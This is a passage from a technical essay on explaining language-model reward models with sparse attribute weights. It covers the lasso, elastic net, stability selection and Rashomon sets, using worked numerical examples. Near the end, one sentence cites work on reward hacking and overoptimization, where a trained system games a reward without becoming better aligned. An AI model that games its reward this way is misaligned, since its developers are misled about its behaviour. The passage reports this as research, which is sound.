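| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 independent variables, 10 relevant | 10 | 10 | 38.9 | 50.8 |
| Ten groups of ten, one relevant variable in each, plus 200 independent variables | 9.99 | 9.98 | 41.5 | 56.9 |
| Fifty groups of ten, five relevant variables in each of four groups | 15.6 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 24.6 |

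Correlations within groups were 0.7 in the second row and 0.9 in the third. The elastic net found more relevant variables only in the third row, where several members of a group mattered. This fits the remark in *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* that a ridge penalty is ideal when there are many predictors and all have some effect. When one member of each group mattered, the elastic net kept 15 more irrelevant variables and found no more relevant ones.

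Grouping can't be the only reason for the longer lists, because the elastic net also kept 12 more irrelevant variables when all the variables were independent. Cross-validation probably compensates for the extra ridge shrinkage by choosing a smaller L1 penalty, which lets more variables in.

### Keeping one member of a group on purpose

Takada, Suzuki and Fujisawa (2017), in *Independently Interpretable Lasso*, divide methods for correlated variables into two families. Grouping selection, which includes the elastic net, keeps or drops correlated variables together. Exclusive selection deliberately keeps only some of them. They prefer exclusive selection because a weight is easier to interpret when no other variable in the model overlaps with it. For example, if detail and completeness both have weights, it is unclear what it would mean to raise detail while holding completeness fixed.

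Their method adds a charge for keeping correlated variables together:

$$\lambda\alpha\sum_{j<k}\frac{|\rho_{jk}|}{1-|\rho_{jk}|}\,|w_j||w_k|,$$

where α now sets the strength of the extra charge. The fraction is 0 for uncorrelated attributes, 1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. This can prevent a summary attribute from replacing one of its components. In their example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated and $X_3=(X_1+X_2)/\sqrt2$. The models $2X_1+X_2$ and $X_1+\sqrt2X_3$ make identical predictions, but the absolute weights add up to 3 in the first and 2.41 in the second, so the lasso prefers the second. With the extra charge, the first becomes cheaper than the second once α exceeds about 0.17.

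Other exclusive methods require the analyst to define the groups first. *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso* (2015) studies a penalty that selects variables within each group and proves that the resulting predictions are consistent under weak assumptions. Takada and colleagues object that forming groups with a correlation cutoff, such as 0.90, can make the results unstable.

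*A Stable Lasso*, from November 2025, takes a simpler approach to exclusive selection. It ranks the variables with a ridge-based method that accounts for their correlations, then fits a lasso in which the penalty on the variable ranked $r$ is multiplied by $1-1/r$. The top variable has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90% of it. This gives higher-ranked variables a consistent advantage over their near-duplicates.

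The main simulations used 100 observations of 1,000 variables in five groups, with correlations from 0.8 to 0.99 within groups and one relevant variable in each. The new method had a median stability of 0.75 on the measure by Nogueira and colleagues, and the ordinary lasso had the lowest median of the methods compared. The new method also selected variables more accurately than the lasso. A version of the adaptive lasso was even more stable but very inaccurate. The method of Takada and colleagues was about as accurate as the new method but less stable and much slower. The comparison that included it took just over 72 hours for 25 datasets. On the mouse gene data, the new method reached a stability of 0.85, while the lasso never exceeded 0.054.

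These stability figures probably overstate how well the results would replicate. *A Stable Lasso* computes the ranking once from the full dataset and reuses it in every subsample, so the figures leave out variation in the ranking itself. Suppose the only two attributes, detail and completeness, predict equally well, and detail ranks first in a sample of 500 pairs. At λ = 0.15, nearly every subsample would keep detail alone, so the selection would look very stable. In a fresh sample, completeness would rank first half the time, and the fit would then keep completeness alone. Two teams with separate samples would reach opposite conclusions about 50% of the time, compared with 10% under the ordinary lasso. The method should do much better when one attribute is the better predictor and the ranking can detect it.

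### Reducing the weight of overlapping rubric items

A developer who needs a reward for training, and not an explanation of human choices, can keep every attribute and reduce the weight of those that overlap. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, do this with rubric items, which are attributes written for one particular prompt. For each prompt, a language model samples eight responses, and a judge compares every pair of them on each of three to five items. This gives each response a win rate on each item. The data-based weight of item $k$ is proportional to

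$$\sigma_k\sum_{\ell\ne k}(1-\rho_{k\ell}),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of its rescaled win rates and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is its correlation with item ℓ across the eight responses. The method then combines these weights with importance weights assigned when the rubric was written.

Suppose the items are detail, completeness and politeness, with equal spreads and the same correlations as before. The sums are 1.1, 1.1 and 2, so the weights are 26%, 26% and 48%. Detail and completeness together count for little more than politeness alone. By contrast, the pair's total weight in the corrected elastic net rises as κ increases.

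Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, with this reward, and it averaged 63.02 out of 100 on four benchmarks. Importance weights alone gave 60.24, and data-based weights that ignored correlation gave 61.46. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation term, because the alternative also measured spread differently. The same model scored both the training responses and the benchmarks, so some of the improvement may be specific to how that model scores. Correlations computed from only eight responses are also very noisy, with a standard error of nearly 0.4 for unrelated items.

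The data-based weights don't use human choices at all. If people cared only about completeness, its weight would still be 26%.

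## Stability selection: counting how often an attribute is kept

If the kept set changes from sample to sample, an analyst can refit the model many times and report only the attributes that nearly every fit keeps. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned this idea into a general method with a limit on the expected number of false selections. The method is good at removing attributes selected by chance, but it can introduce a new error by dropping every member of a correlated group.

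### The procedure

1. Draw a random half of the preference pairs, without replacement.
2. Fit the L1-penalized model to that half and record the kept set. The analyst can fix λ, or lower it until a chosen number of attributes has entered.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each attribute, calculate the selection proportion, which is the share of half-samples in which the fit kept it.
5. Report the attributes whose proportion reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

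If the analyst tries several values of λ, each attribute's highest proportion counts.

In the earlier experiment with shuffled gene measurements, cross-validation selected 14 noise genes. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead ranked genes by how often they were kept, the first four were all genuine.

The extra computation is modest. When there are more pairs than attributes, 100 fits on half the data take about 5.5 times as much computation as tenfold cross-validation. The language-model judge, the most computationally intensive part of the pipeline, only has to score the responses once.

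(The theory assumes independent observations. Pairs that share a prompt or an annotator are not independent, so it seems safer to draw half of the prompts or annotators than half of the pairs.)

### The bound on false selections

Let $d$ be the number of attributes, $q$ the average number that a fit to half the data keeps, and τ the threshold, which must be above one half. If $V$ is the number of irrelevant attributes that the procedure reports, then

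$$E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\tau-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{d}.$$

With 87 attributes, 10 kept per fit and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 87), or about 1.4. It can be greater than one because it applies to an expected count, not a probability, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out. A threshold of 0.6 would raise it to 5.7. Meinshausen and Bühlmann find that the selected variables hardly change between those two thresholds, so the difference may arise largely because the bound is loose.

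The bound is restrictive for the short lists of attributes that language models usually propose. For a threshold of 0.9, the table shows how many attributes each fit may keep if the expected number of false selections must be at most one.

| Attributes on the list | Most that each fit may keep | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 29 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 87 | 8 | 0.92 |

The selection proportions add up to $q$, so if each fit keeps three attributes, at most three can reach 0.9. An analyst with 15 attributes who wants this guarantee therefore can't report more than three, even if people care about more.

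The proof assumes that the fit is no worse than random guessing at picking relevant attributes, which is a mild assumption. It also assumes that the irrelevant attributes are exchangeable, meaning roughly that each is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this second assumption is perhaps stronger than one would wish, though the bound held up well in their numerical examples. It is a bad assumption for named attributes. If people care about completeness and not about detail, detail is still far more likely to be selected than an irrelevant attribute that is unrelated to everything, because detail is correlated with completeness.

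### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed how the halves are drawn. They repeatedly split the data into two non-overlapping halves and fit the model to each half. They recommend 50 splits, which gives 100 fits, as before.

Splitting the data this way leads to a short proof of the bound. Suppose the fit keeps an attribute in a random half-sample with probability $p$. The two halves of a split contain different observations, so the fit keeps the attribute in both with probability $p^2$. To reach a selection proportion of 0.9, the attribute has to be in both kept sets in at least 80% of the splits, because each split where it is missing from a half costs at least half a split's worth of selections. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most

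$$\frac{p^2}{2\tau-1}.$$

An attribute with the average selection probability of 10/87, or 11.5%, therefore passes with probability at most 1.7%. Adding this up over the 87 attributes gives the earlier figure of 1.4.

This argument doesn't use exchangeability or the guessing assumption, and it holds for any number of splits, even one. The original proof requires a fit to every possible half-sample, which is infeasible for real datasets. However, the new result applies to attributes with a low selection probability, not to irrelevant ones. Shah and Samworth think this is the right target, since lasso fits can only show which attributes the lasso tends to keep. They also prove a matching bound on how many attributes with a high selection probability the procedure misses.

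They also tighten the bound. Markov's inequality allows for an odd worst case, in which the share of splits where an attribute is in both kept sets is either zero or exactly 80%. If the distribution of that share has a single peak instead, the factor of 1.25 in the example falls to about 0.43, and the bound from 1.4 to 0.5. An analyst with 15 attributes could then let each fit keep five instead of three.

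A stronger assumption about the shape gives an even tighter bound, which Shah and Samworth tested on 62 tissue samples with 1,908 gene measurements each. They used L1-penalized logistic regression, the same kind of fit as a penalized Bradley–Terry model. When each fit kept eight genes and the expected number of low-probability selections was limited to 0.5, stability selection kept an average of 1.1 genes under the original bound and 5.1 under the new one. The error rate in distinguishing tumours from normal tissue fell from about 22% to 16%.

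Melikechi and Miller (2024) argue in *Integrated path stability selection* that loose bounds still cause the method to select very few features. Their version averages each variable's selection proportion over a range of λ, whereas the original takes the maximum. They report bounds that are orders of magnitude stronger for the same amount of computation.

Tighter bounds help less when attributes are correlated. In Shah and Samworth's simulations, the procedure lost some power once correlations reached 0.75, because the selection probabilities were then spread out between 0 and 1.

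### Vote splitting

Suppose again that detail and completeness each have a true correlation of 0.30 with the choice, and that their correlation with each other is 0.9. Suppose also that a third attribute, humour, is unrelated to both and has a correlation of 0.25 with the choice. With 1,000 pairs, each half-sample has 500, and the average selection proportions are roughly as follows.

| Kept by the fit | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.25 |
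| --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | 77% | 56% |
| Completeness | 77% | 56% |
| At least one of the two | nearly 100% | 91% |
| Humour | 99% | 50% |

At λ = 0.15 and a threshold of 0.9, stability selection would usually select only humour. Detail and completeness are both better predictors than humour, and nearly every fit keeps one of them, but which one varies between fits, so each usually falls below the threshold. This is called vote splitting, a name from a 2013 comment by Shah and Samworth. A single lasso fit to the same data would have kept one of the two.

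The problem gets worse as the group grows. According to Faletto and Bien, if $q$ attributes are equally good stand-ins for something people care about, and each fit keeps one of them, each attribute's selection proportion tends towards 1/$q$. For example, *JudgeProfile* includes depth, explanatory depth, detail level and elaboration. If these four were interchangeable, each would be kept in about 25% of fits, even if thoroughness mattered more to people than anything else.

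Faletto and Bien prove a version of this as a corollary of their theorem about two stand-ins and a weaker signal. They keep the first two variables to enter each half-sample's fit as λ falls. The expected proportion of half-samples that keep a variable is then at most one half for each stand-in and one for the weaker signal, apart from error terms that vanish as the sample grows. The proof requires the theorem's narrow conditions, and the half-samples themselves must be large enough to meet them. I take the corollary as proof that the weaker signal can rank above the stand-ins, and would use simulations to estimate how often it does.

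Their own simulation is much closer to a realistic case. Each dataset has 200 observations of 100 features:

- 10 stand-ins for an unobserved signal, which has a coefficient of 1.5. Each has a correlation of 0.9 with the signal.
- 10 independent weaker signals, with coefficients from 1 down to about 0.32.
- 80 features that are pure noise.

Each of the ten stand-ins for the unobserved signal predicts the outcome better than any of the other features does. But in the dataset whose ranking Faletto and Bien show, all ten had lower selection proportions than many of the weaker signals. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, stability selection typically selected none of the stand-ins, so its predictions were worse than the lasso's at most model sizes. The loss is large because the unobserved signal accounts for about 43% of the predictable variation in the outcome, and the other features can't make up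 for it.

Stability selection was also the most stable method at most model sizes, by Nogueira and colleagues' measure, because it left out the stand-ins every time. An analyst who compared methods on stability alone would have picked the one that missed the most important signal.

### Counting clusters instead of attributes

The obvious fix is to count a group as selected whenever a fit keeps any of its members. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention this possibility, and Faletto and Bien develop it into cluster stability selection. The analyst first divides the attributes into clusters, then fits the model to each half-sample using the individual attributes, as before. A cluster's selection proportion is the share of half-samples in which the fit keeps at least one attribute from that cluster.

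If a cluster passes the threshold, the final model uses a weighted average of its members. Faletto and Bien propose three ways to choose the weights: weight the members in proportion to how often each was selected, weight them equally, or put all the weight on the member selected most often. The invented example below has three clusters, two of which have a single member.

| Attribute | Attribute's proportion | Cluster's proportion | Proportional weight | Equal weight | Most-kept weight |
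| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | 55% | 96% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Completeness | 44% | 96% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Use of examples | 11% | 96% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Politeness | 92% | 92% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Humour | 30% | 30% | – | – | – |

With a threshold of 0.9, ordinary stability selection reports politeness alone. The cluster version reports politeness and the first cluster, and the final model has one coefficient for each. (The 96% is extra information. It depends on how often the fits kept two members at once, so one can't calculate it from the 55%, 44% and 11%.)

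Faletto and Bien show that if all the members measure the same underlying quality, the ideal weight for each is proportional to one over the variance of its scoring error. In the earlier case, where scoring error makes up 2% of the variance in detail and 15% in completeness, the ideal weights are about 0.90 and 0.10. At λ = 0.15 with half-samples of 500, the fits would keep detail 96% of the time and completeness 40%, so weights proportional to these frequencies would be 0.71 and 0.29. These are better than equal weights, but in this case putting all the weight on detail would be even better.

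In their simulations, averaging the stand-ins did better than using only one. When all ten stand-ins were equally good, equal weights beat using only the stand-in kept most often. Proportional weights predicted best when five stand-ins had a correlation of 0.9 with the signal and ten had 0.5.

The averaged cluster is a reasonable way to explain a reward, because it leaves open whether people wanted detail or completeness. But the weights are never negative, so every member of a cluster affects the reward in the same direction. A cluster containing detail and length would therefore have the same problem as the elastic net if people like one and dislike the other.

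The error bound also applies to clusters, however the attributes are divided, but it is weaker because there are fewer clusters than attributes. If 87 attributes form 30 clusters and each fit keeps members of 8 clusters, the bound at a threshold of 0.9 is 2.7, compared with 0.9 when each fit keeps 8 of the 87 attributes.

A more serious difficulty is that the analyst has to choose the clusters in advance. In an application to plant genetics, Faletto and Bien used single-linkage clustering with a cutoff of 0.5. This method joins two variables if a chain of sufficiently high correlations connects them. Among the HelpSteer2 ratings, coherence has a correlation of 0.50 with helpfulness, right at that cutoff. Chains can also join unrelated attributes. In the thoroughness example from an earlier section, correctness and detail are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.67 with thoroughness,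 so all three would be in one cluster. The final model would then have a single coefficient for correctness and detail, even though people care about them separately.

### Several models instead of one

Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, present feature subspace stability selection, which doesn't use fixed clusters. It measures how well the attributes kept in a fit reproduce a given attribute, rather than recording only whether that attribute was kept. For a single attribute, the measure is the share of its variance that the kept attributes explain in a linear regression, averaged over the half-samples.

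In the table on vote splitting, with λ = 0.15, about 77% of the fits keep detail. Nearly all the others keep completeness, which explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance in detail. The stability of detail is therefore about

$$0.775+0.225\times0.81\approx0.96,$$

and it passes a threshold of 0.9. So does completeness.

That alone would put two near-duplicates in the same model. To prevent this, a set's stability is measured on the weighted combination of its members that the fits explain worst on average. For detail and completeness, that combination is the difference between them. A fit that keeps both attributes explains all of the variance in this difference, but a fit that keeps only one explains 5%. About 55% of the fits keep both and the rest keep only one, so the pair's stability is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.57, which is too low to pass.

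The method then searches for sets that pass but would fail if any other attribute were added. Here it would find two, detail with humour and completeness with humour. I think this is the most informative output of any method in this section, because it shows that the data support humour and one of the other two, and that it can be either one.

The strongest published results come from fits that limit the number of features directly, without an L1 penalty. In one such test, on a synthetic dataset with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection selected no features and had a test error of 17.38. The cluster version selected 8 features and had an error of 9.20, and the subspace version selected 12 and had an error of 0.32. In another synthetic experiment, Zhang and colleagues also used the lasso, which is relevant to the preference models described here. The table shows averages over 500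 repetitions, with each method at its best setting for prediction.

| Method, using the lasso | Test error | False positives | Agreement between repeated runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasso alone | 0.19 | 4.52 | 0.73 |
| Stability selection | 0.19 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Cluster version | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Subspace version | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The last two columns use measures that give partial credit for correlated features. All three versions removed most of the lasso's false positives, and the differences between them are small relative to their standard deviations. Ordinary stability selection found about as many true features as the others, so vote splitting evidently did little damage here, possibly because the best settings let each fit keep enough features to include several members of a group.

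The subspace method would work for a Bradley–Terry model if the fit on each half-sample were logistic, with no other change. Finding every stable set can be slow when there are many attributes, and the list can be long. Zhang and colleagues searched for 50 stable sets in breast cancer data with 1,111 gene measurements and found all 50. Sets that could replace each other mostly differed by swapping one gene for a highly correlated one.

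### A stand-in can pass every time

A high selection proportion is evidence that the fit would keep the attribute again on similar data, not that people care about it. In the thoroughness example, with 1,000 pairs and λ = 0.2, nearly every fit to a half-sample would keep the stand-in, thoroughness. Correctness and detail, which people do care about, would each be kept in only about 13% of fits, so stability selection would report thoroughness alone.

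Complementary pairs don't help, because their guarantee covers only attributes with a low selection probability, and thoroughness has one close to 1. The subspace measure doesn't help either, because thoroughness is in nearly every kept set. The judge tends to call correct or detailed responses thorough, and this tendency is present in every half of the data.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann offer a partial remedy, the randomised lasso. In each refit, it raises the penalty on a random selection of attributes, for example to five times λ on about half of them. They prove that, with enough refits, this method can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails, if the real effects are large enough and a weaker condition on the correlations holds. In their gene experiment, it ranked all six genuine genes ahead of the noise.

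With those penalties applied to the true correlations in the thoroughness example, and no sampling noise, every refit would keep correctness and detail if λ were below about 0.007. Only 62.5% would keep thoroughness, so a threshold of 0.9 would correctly exclude it. At λ = 0.05, each of the three attributes would be kept in 62.5% of refits, so none would pass. The method can therefore work here, but only at a penalty so small that an analyst would need many pairs to keep noise from hiding the difference.

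Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, remove the correlations before selection. They rank the variables by predictive power, replace each one with the part that the variables ranked above it can't explain, and run stability selection on the results. The outcome depends heavily on the ranking. In a toy example where one variable was an exact multiple of another, the lasso kept whichever ranked first. They prove that the irrepresentable condition holds after decorrelation if every relevant variable ranks above the irrelevant ones correlated with it. Thoroughness has the highest correlation with the choice, so a ranking by correlation would put it first, and the fits would still keep it. The ridge-based ranking that Nouraie and colleagues use takes the other attributes into account and could put thoroughness last, but only if there are enough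 pairs to distinguish its weight of zero from the 0.3 on correctness and detail.

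## Why a sparse account of a reward can be unfaithful

People who read a list of weighted attributes usually want to know more than whether a new sample would reproduce it. Suppose the list contains only detail, with a weight of 0.15. A reader could take it to mean any of these:

- The fitted model scores responses on detail and nothing else.
- Detail drove the choices, whether people made them or a larger reward model did.
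- Detail will still predict the choices when the responses change.

Each of these senses of "faithful" is reasonable, but a sparse linear fit guarantees only that the list is faithful to the fitted model.

### What the list describes exactly

In a linear model the reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores, so an attribute with a weight of zero can't affect it, and anyone with the scores can recompute the reward by hand. A fit that keeps all 29 attributes on a list can be described just as exactly, and sparsity only makes the description short enough to read.

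A sparse reward model's list of nonzero weights shows which of the judge's scores affect the reward, not which of the properties those scores are named after. For example, if the judge gives correct responses higher scores for detail, and detail has a positive weight, fixing a factual error will raise the reward even though correctness has a weight of zero. When an analyst fits a sparse model to the choices of a neural reward model, the list is an exact description of only the sparse model, not the neural one.

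### Many lists that predict about equally well

Breiman (2001) introduced the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that someone modelling the data therefore can't determine which of these models generated it.

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, make this precise. If $L(f)$ is the loss of a model and $f^*$ is the best model in its class, the Rashomon set contains every model with

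$$L(f)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,L(f^*),$$

where ε is the loss of fit that the analyst will tolerate. We can work this out for detail and completeness, which have correlations of 0.30 and 0.28 with the choice and 0.9 with each other. The table compares three unpenalized squared-error fits. Its last two columns use a measure of importance that Dong and Rudin also use: how much the error rises when one scrambles an attribute's values, so that they carry no information.

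| Attributes in the model | Loss above the best | Choices predicted | Rise in error, detail scrambled | Rise in error, completeness scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0 | 62.3% | 0.128 | 0.006 |
| Detail only | 0.06% | 62.3% | 0.180 | 0 |
| Completeness only | 1.3% | 61.4% | 0 | 0.157 |

(The percentages of choices predicted here and below assume that the attribute differences and the noise in people's choices are normally distributed.)

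Replacing detail with completeness lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. On 1,000 held-out pairs, that difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a test of that size couldn't reliably show which model is better. Yet a reader would draw opposite conclusions from the two models about which attribute matters. Dong and Rudin plot the importance of one variable against that of another for every good model, and a downward slope means each variable is important only when the other isn't. They note that this can happen when the variables are highly correlated.

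With a tolerance of 2%, the weight on detail can range from −0.06 to 0.56 and the weight on completeness from −0.26 to 0.36. If the two attributes were uncorrelated but predicted the choices equally well on their own, the ranges would be 0.17 to 0.43 and 0.15 to 0.41. Neither of those ranges includes zero, so no good model could leave out either attribute.

The number of similarly predictive lists grows quickly with the number of attributes kept. If an L1 fit keeps five attributes and each has three near-synonyms among the candidates, 4⁵ = 1,024 five-attribute lists would predict about equally well.

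Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual cases, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Even if detail and completeness had a correlation of 0.9, a reward based on one would rank about 14% of response pairs differently from a reward based on the other.

With enough pairs, an analyst can distinguish models whose losses differ by 1.3%, but the attribute that predicts better isn't necessarily the one people respond to. As an earlier example showed, inconsistent scoring alone can produce a gap of this size, however many pairs there are. A sensible tolerance has to cover such a gap, as 2% does.

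### Reporting a range instead of one model

Analysts can report the range of an attribute's importance across all the good models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model class reliance as the lowest and highest degree to which any well-performing model in a class relies on a variable. The low end for the completeness attribute would be zero, because the good models include one that uses only detail. An attribute whose low end is well above zero has much better support, since every good model relies on it.

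Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the formula, so they fitted a flexible class of models to its scores. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors. An analyst trying to explain a closed reward model from its choices is in much the same position.

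The inference assumes that at least one good model in the class depends on the variable as much as COMPAS does. For preferences, this assumption can fail if people respond to something that isn't among the candidate attributes, because then every good model may rely on stand-ins for it. The range can also vary between samples. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing measures of importance for whole Rashomon sets are unstable.

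### What a zero weight means

An attribute with a weight of zero in an L1 fit adds little to the fit given the other attributes, but people may still care about it. The table shows the running example at λ = 0.15, with an unrelated fourth attribute that nobody cares about.

| Attribute | Correlation with the choice | Choices predicted alone | Leftover correlation | L1 weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
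| Detail | 0.30 | 62.3% | 0.150 | 0.15 |
| Completeness | 0.28 | 61.4% | 0.145 | 0 |
| Politeness | 0.12 | 54.8% | 0.120 | 0 |
| Unrelated attribute | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |

Completeness has a weight of zero because detail already explains most of what completeness could explain. Politeness has a weight of zero because its effect is too small relative to λ, and only the last attribute has a weight of zero because people ignore it. Developers who publish a sparse list could include the two columns of correlations for the dropped attributes so that readers can tell at least some of these cases apart.

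*What's In My Human Feedback?* gives an example of how an attribute's apparent importance depends on which other attributes are in the regression. Movva and colleagues took the ten most predictive features their method found in each of five preference datasets. In regressions containing those features and response length, 43 of the 50 were statistically significant. When they added ten features from a rival method to each regression, using the same preference data, only 34 remained significant.

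A weight can also be zero because the two responses in a pair never differed on the attribute. If both responses in every pair are equally secular, for example, we can't learn whether people prefer secular answers, however many pairs we collect. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs "measurable preferences", and these depend on how developers generate the responses. Participants in PRISM and in another dataset, Community Alignment, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they refused. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in topic.

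Disagreement between people can also hide a preference. In Community Alignment, annotators' weights on writing in paragraphs rather than lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. If the average had been zero with the same spread, a pooled fit would have found no effect, even though the typical annotator would have had a weight of about 0.34 in either direction.

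### Fitting one feature at a time

Movva and colleagues avoid competition between features by fitting a separate regression for each one, controlling only for length. For each dataset, they train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the text embeddings of the two responses. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature's activity on new pairs.

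With separate regressions, a feature's estimate doesn't depend on which other features the analyst included. If detail and completeness were both on the list, both would get large weights, and neither could push the other to zero. Separate regressions therefore seem better than an L1 fit for finding every feature that might matter.

But each estimate also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the feature, apart from length. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower than those they competed with. The feature seems to have been largely a stand-in for going off topic. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators identified as politically centrist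 or left-leaning.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. An attribute fitted alone gets a weight of approximately $w_1+\rho w_2$, as in the earlier example with formatting features. Suppose sustainability has no effect of its own, relevance has a weight of 0.8, and their correlation is −0.35. Sustainability then gets a weight of about −0.28, which is the average weight Movva and colleagues estimate for it across annotators. Adding relevance to the regression would fix this, but an L1 fit without relevance among its candidates would have the same problem.

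They did check one of their more worrying findings in this way. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, responses that avoided sexual content did worse. This might have reflected a dislike of refusals, which had the largest effect in that dataset. The finding held when they controlled for refusal and when they removed every pair that contained a refusal. That rules out one alternative explanation, but there could be others. They say in a footnote that they can't be sure any of their features causes people's preferences.

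The paper's two main validation results are also easy to over-interpret. On average, the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. This figure measures how well the features predict preferences, and it comes from a joint regression on all the features, not from the separate regressions that produced the effects. It ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, an older dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

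The other result comes closer to testing people's reasons. For 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment, annotators had explained in writing why they chose a response. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features most active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. If the active features also matched by coincidence a third of the time, about 41% of explanations would have a real match.

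This is decent evidence that the features correspond to differences people notice, but not that the weights are right. The comparison used active features regardless of their estimated effect, so a feature with zero weight could have matched just as well. People's explanations of their own choices are also unreliable, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the responses change

Suppose people care equally about detail and correctness, both standardized, and an L1 fit keeps only detail. The correlation between the fitted reward and the true reward is then

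$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two attributes. With ρ = 0.9, this is 0.97, and the fitted reward looks excellent. If the developer switches to responses in which detail and correctness are unrelated, it falls to 0.71.

The table also shows how often the two rewards rank responses differently and how well each predicts people's choices. The amount of noise in those choices is the same in every row and is set so that the true reward predicts 70% of them when ρ = 0.9.

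| Correlation between attributes | Correlation of fitted and true reward | Pairs ranked differently | Choices predicted, true reward | Choices predicted, detail only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 7% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 17% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 25% | 65.4% | 60.7% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% | 61.4% | 55.6% |

On the original data, leaving out correctness lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which an analyst would probably accept for a shorter list. After the correlation disappears, the same omission lowers accuracy by 4.7 points. Cross-validation can't detect this in advance, because the held-out pairs contain the same correlation as the rest.

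Things are worse if the L1 fit keeps a pure stand-in. If people care only about correctness, a reward based on detail has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward at first and zero afterwards. Splitting the weight equally, as ridge tends to do, limits the damage. These are the correlations with the true reward once detail and correctness have become unrelated:

| What people care about | Detail only | Equal weights |
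| --- | --- | --- |
| Both equally | 0.71 | 1 |
| Detail | 1 | 0.71 |
| Correctness | 0 | 0.71 |

While ρ was still 0.9, all six correlations were at least 0.90, so the original data would barely have distinguished these cases. Equal weights are a hedge that never fails completely, but they are correct only if people care about both attributes equally.

Correlations are likely to change, because training a chat system on a reward changes its responses. If ρ is 0.9 at first, responses two standard deviations above average on detail will also be about 1.8 standard deviations above average on correctness. But a system can learn to add detail without checking facts, and then the gain in correctness disappears. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites work on reward hacking and overoptimization as evidence that high accuracy on familiar preference data doesn't imply that a reward will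 produce well-aligned behaviour.

An experiment outside preference modelling shows the same divergence. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compares decision-making policies that formal verification had confirmed to behave identically in their original environment. The policies still relied on different input features and behaved differently when the environment changed.

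### Editing the weights

A developer may want to change a reward as well as read it, for example by lowering the weight on detail because responses have become too long. This only works properly if the model also includes the attributes that detail was standing in for.

Suppose again that people care equally about detail and correctness, with weights of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. A model that contains only detail gives it a weight of 1.9 (ignoring shrinkage), because detail gets credit for most of the effect of correctness. To remove excess detail, the developer subtracts 2 from the weight on detail in each model. The full model becomes correctness minus detail, so it favours responses that are more correct than their level of detail would suggest. Its correlation with correctness is still positive, at 0.22. The short model becomes −0.1 times detail, so it favours the least detailed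 responses. Its correlation with correctness is −0.9, which means it also tends to favour less correct responses.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, try to prevent this by starting from a very broad list. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour. They say broad coverage is necessary because otherwise changing the weight on one behaviour may shift behaviours not on the list in uncontrolled ways.

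They shortened the list to 89 items without using an L1 penalty. They kept items whose scores varied enough in at least one of their four test settings, along with any they planned to edit. This rule doesn't use anyone's choices, so it can't drop an item just because a correlated item predicts better. But it drops items that rarely apply, and those items then have no weight to edit if they become relevant later.

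Gaebler and colleagues estimated the weights with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. They fitted it by maximum likelihood with no penalty. For each of three open language models, they used about 800 rankings that the language model had made with the constitution as a guide.

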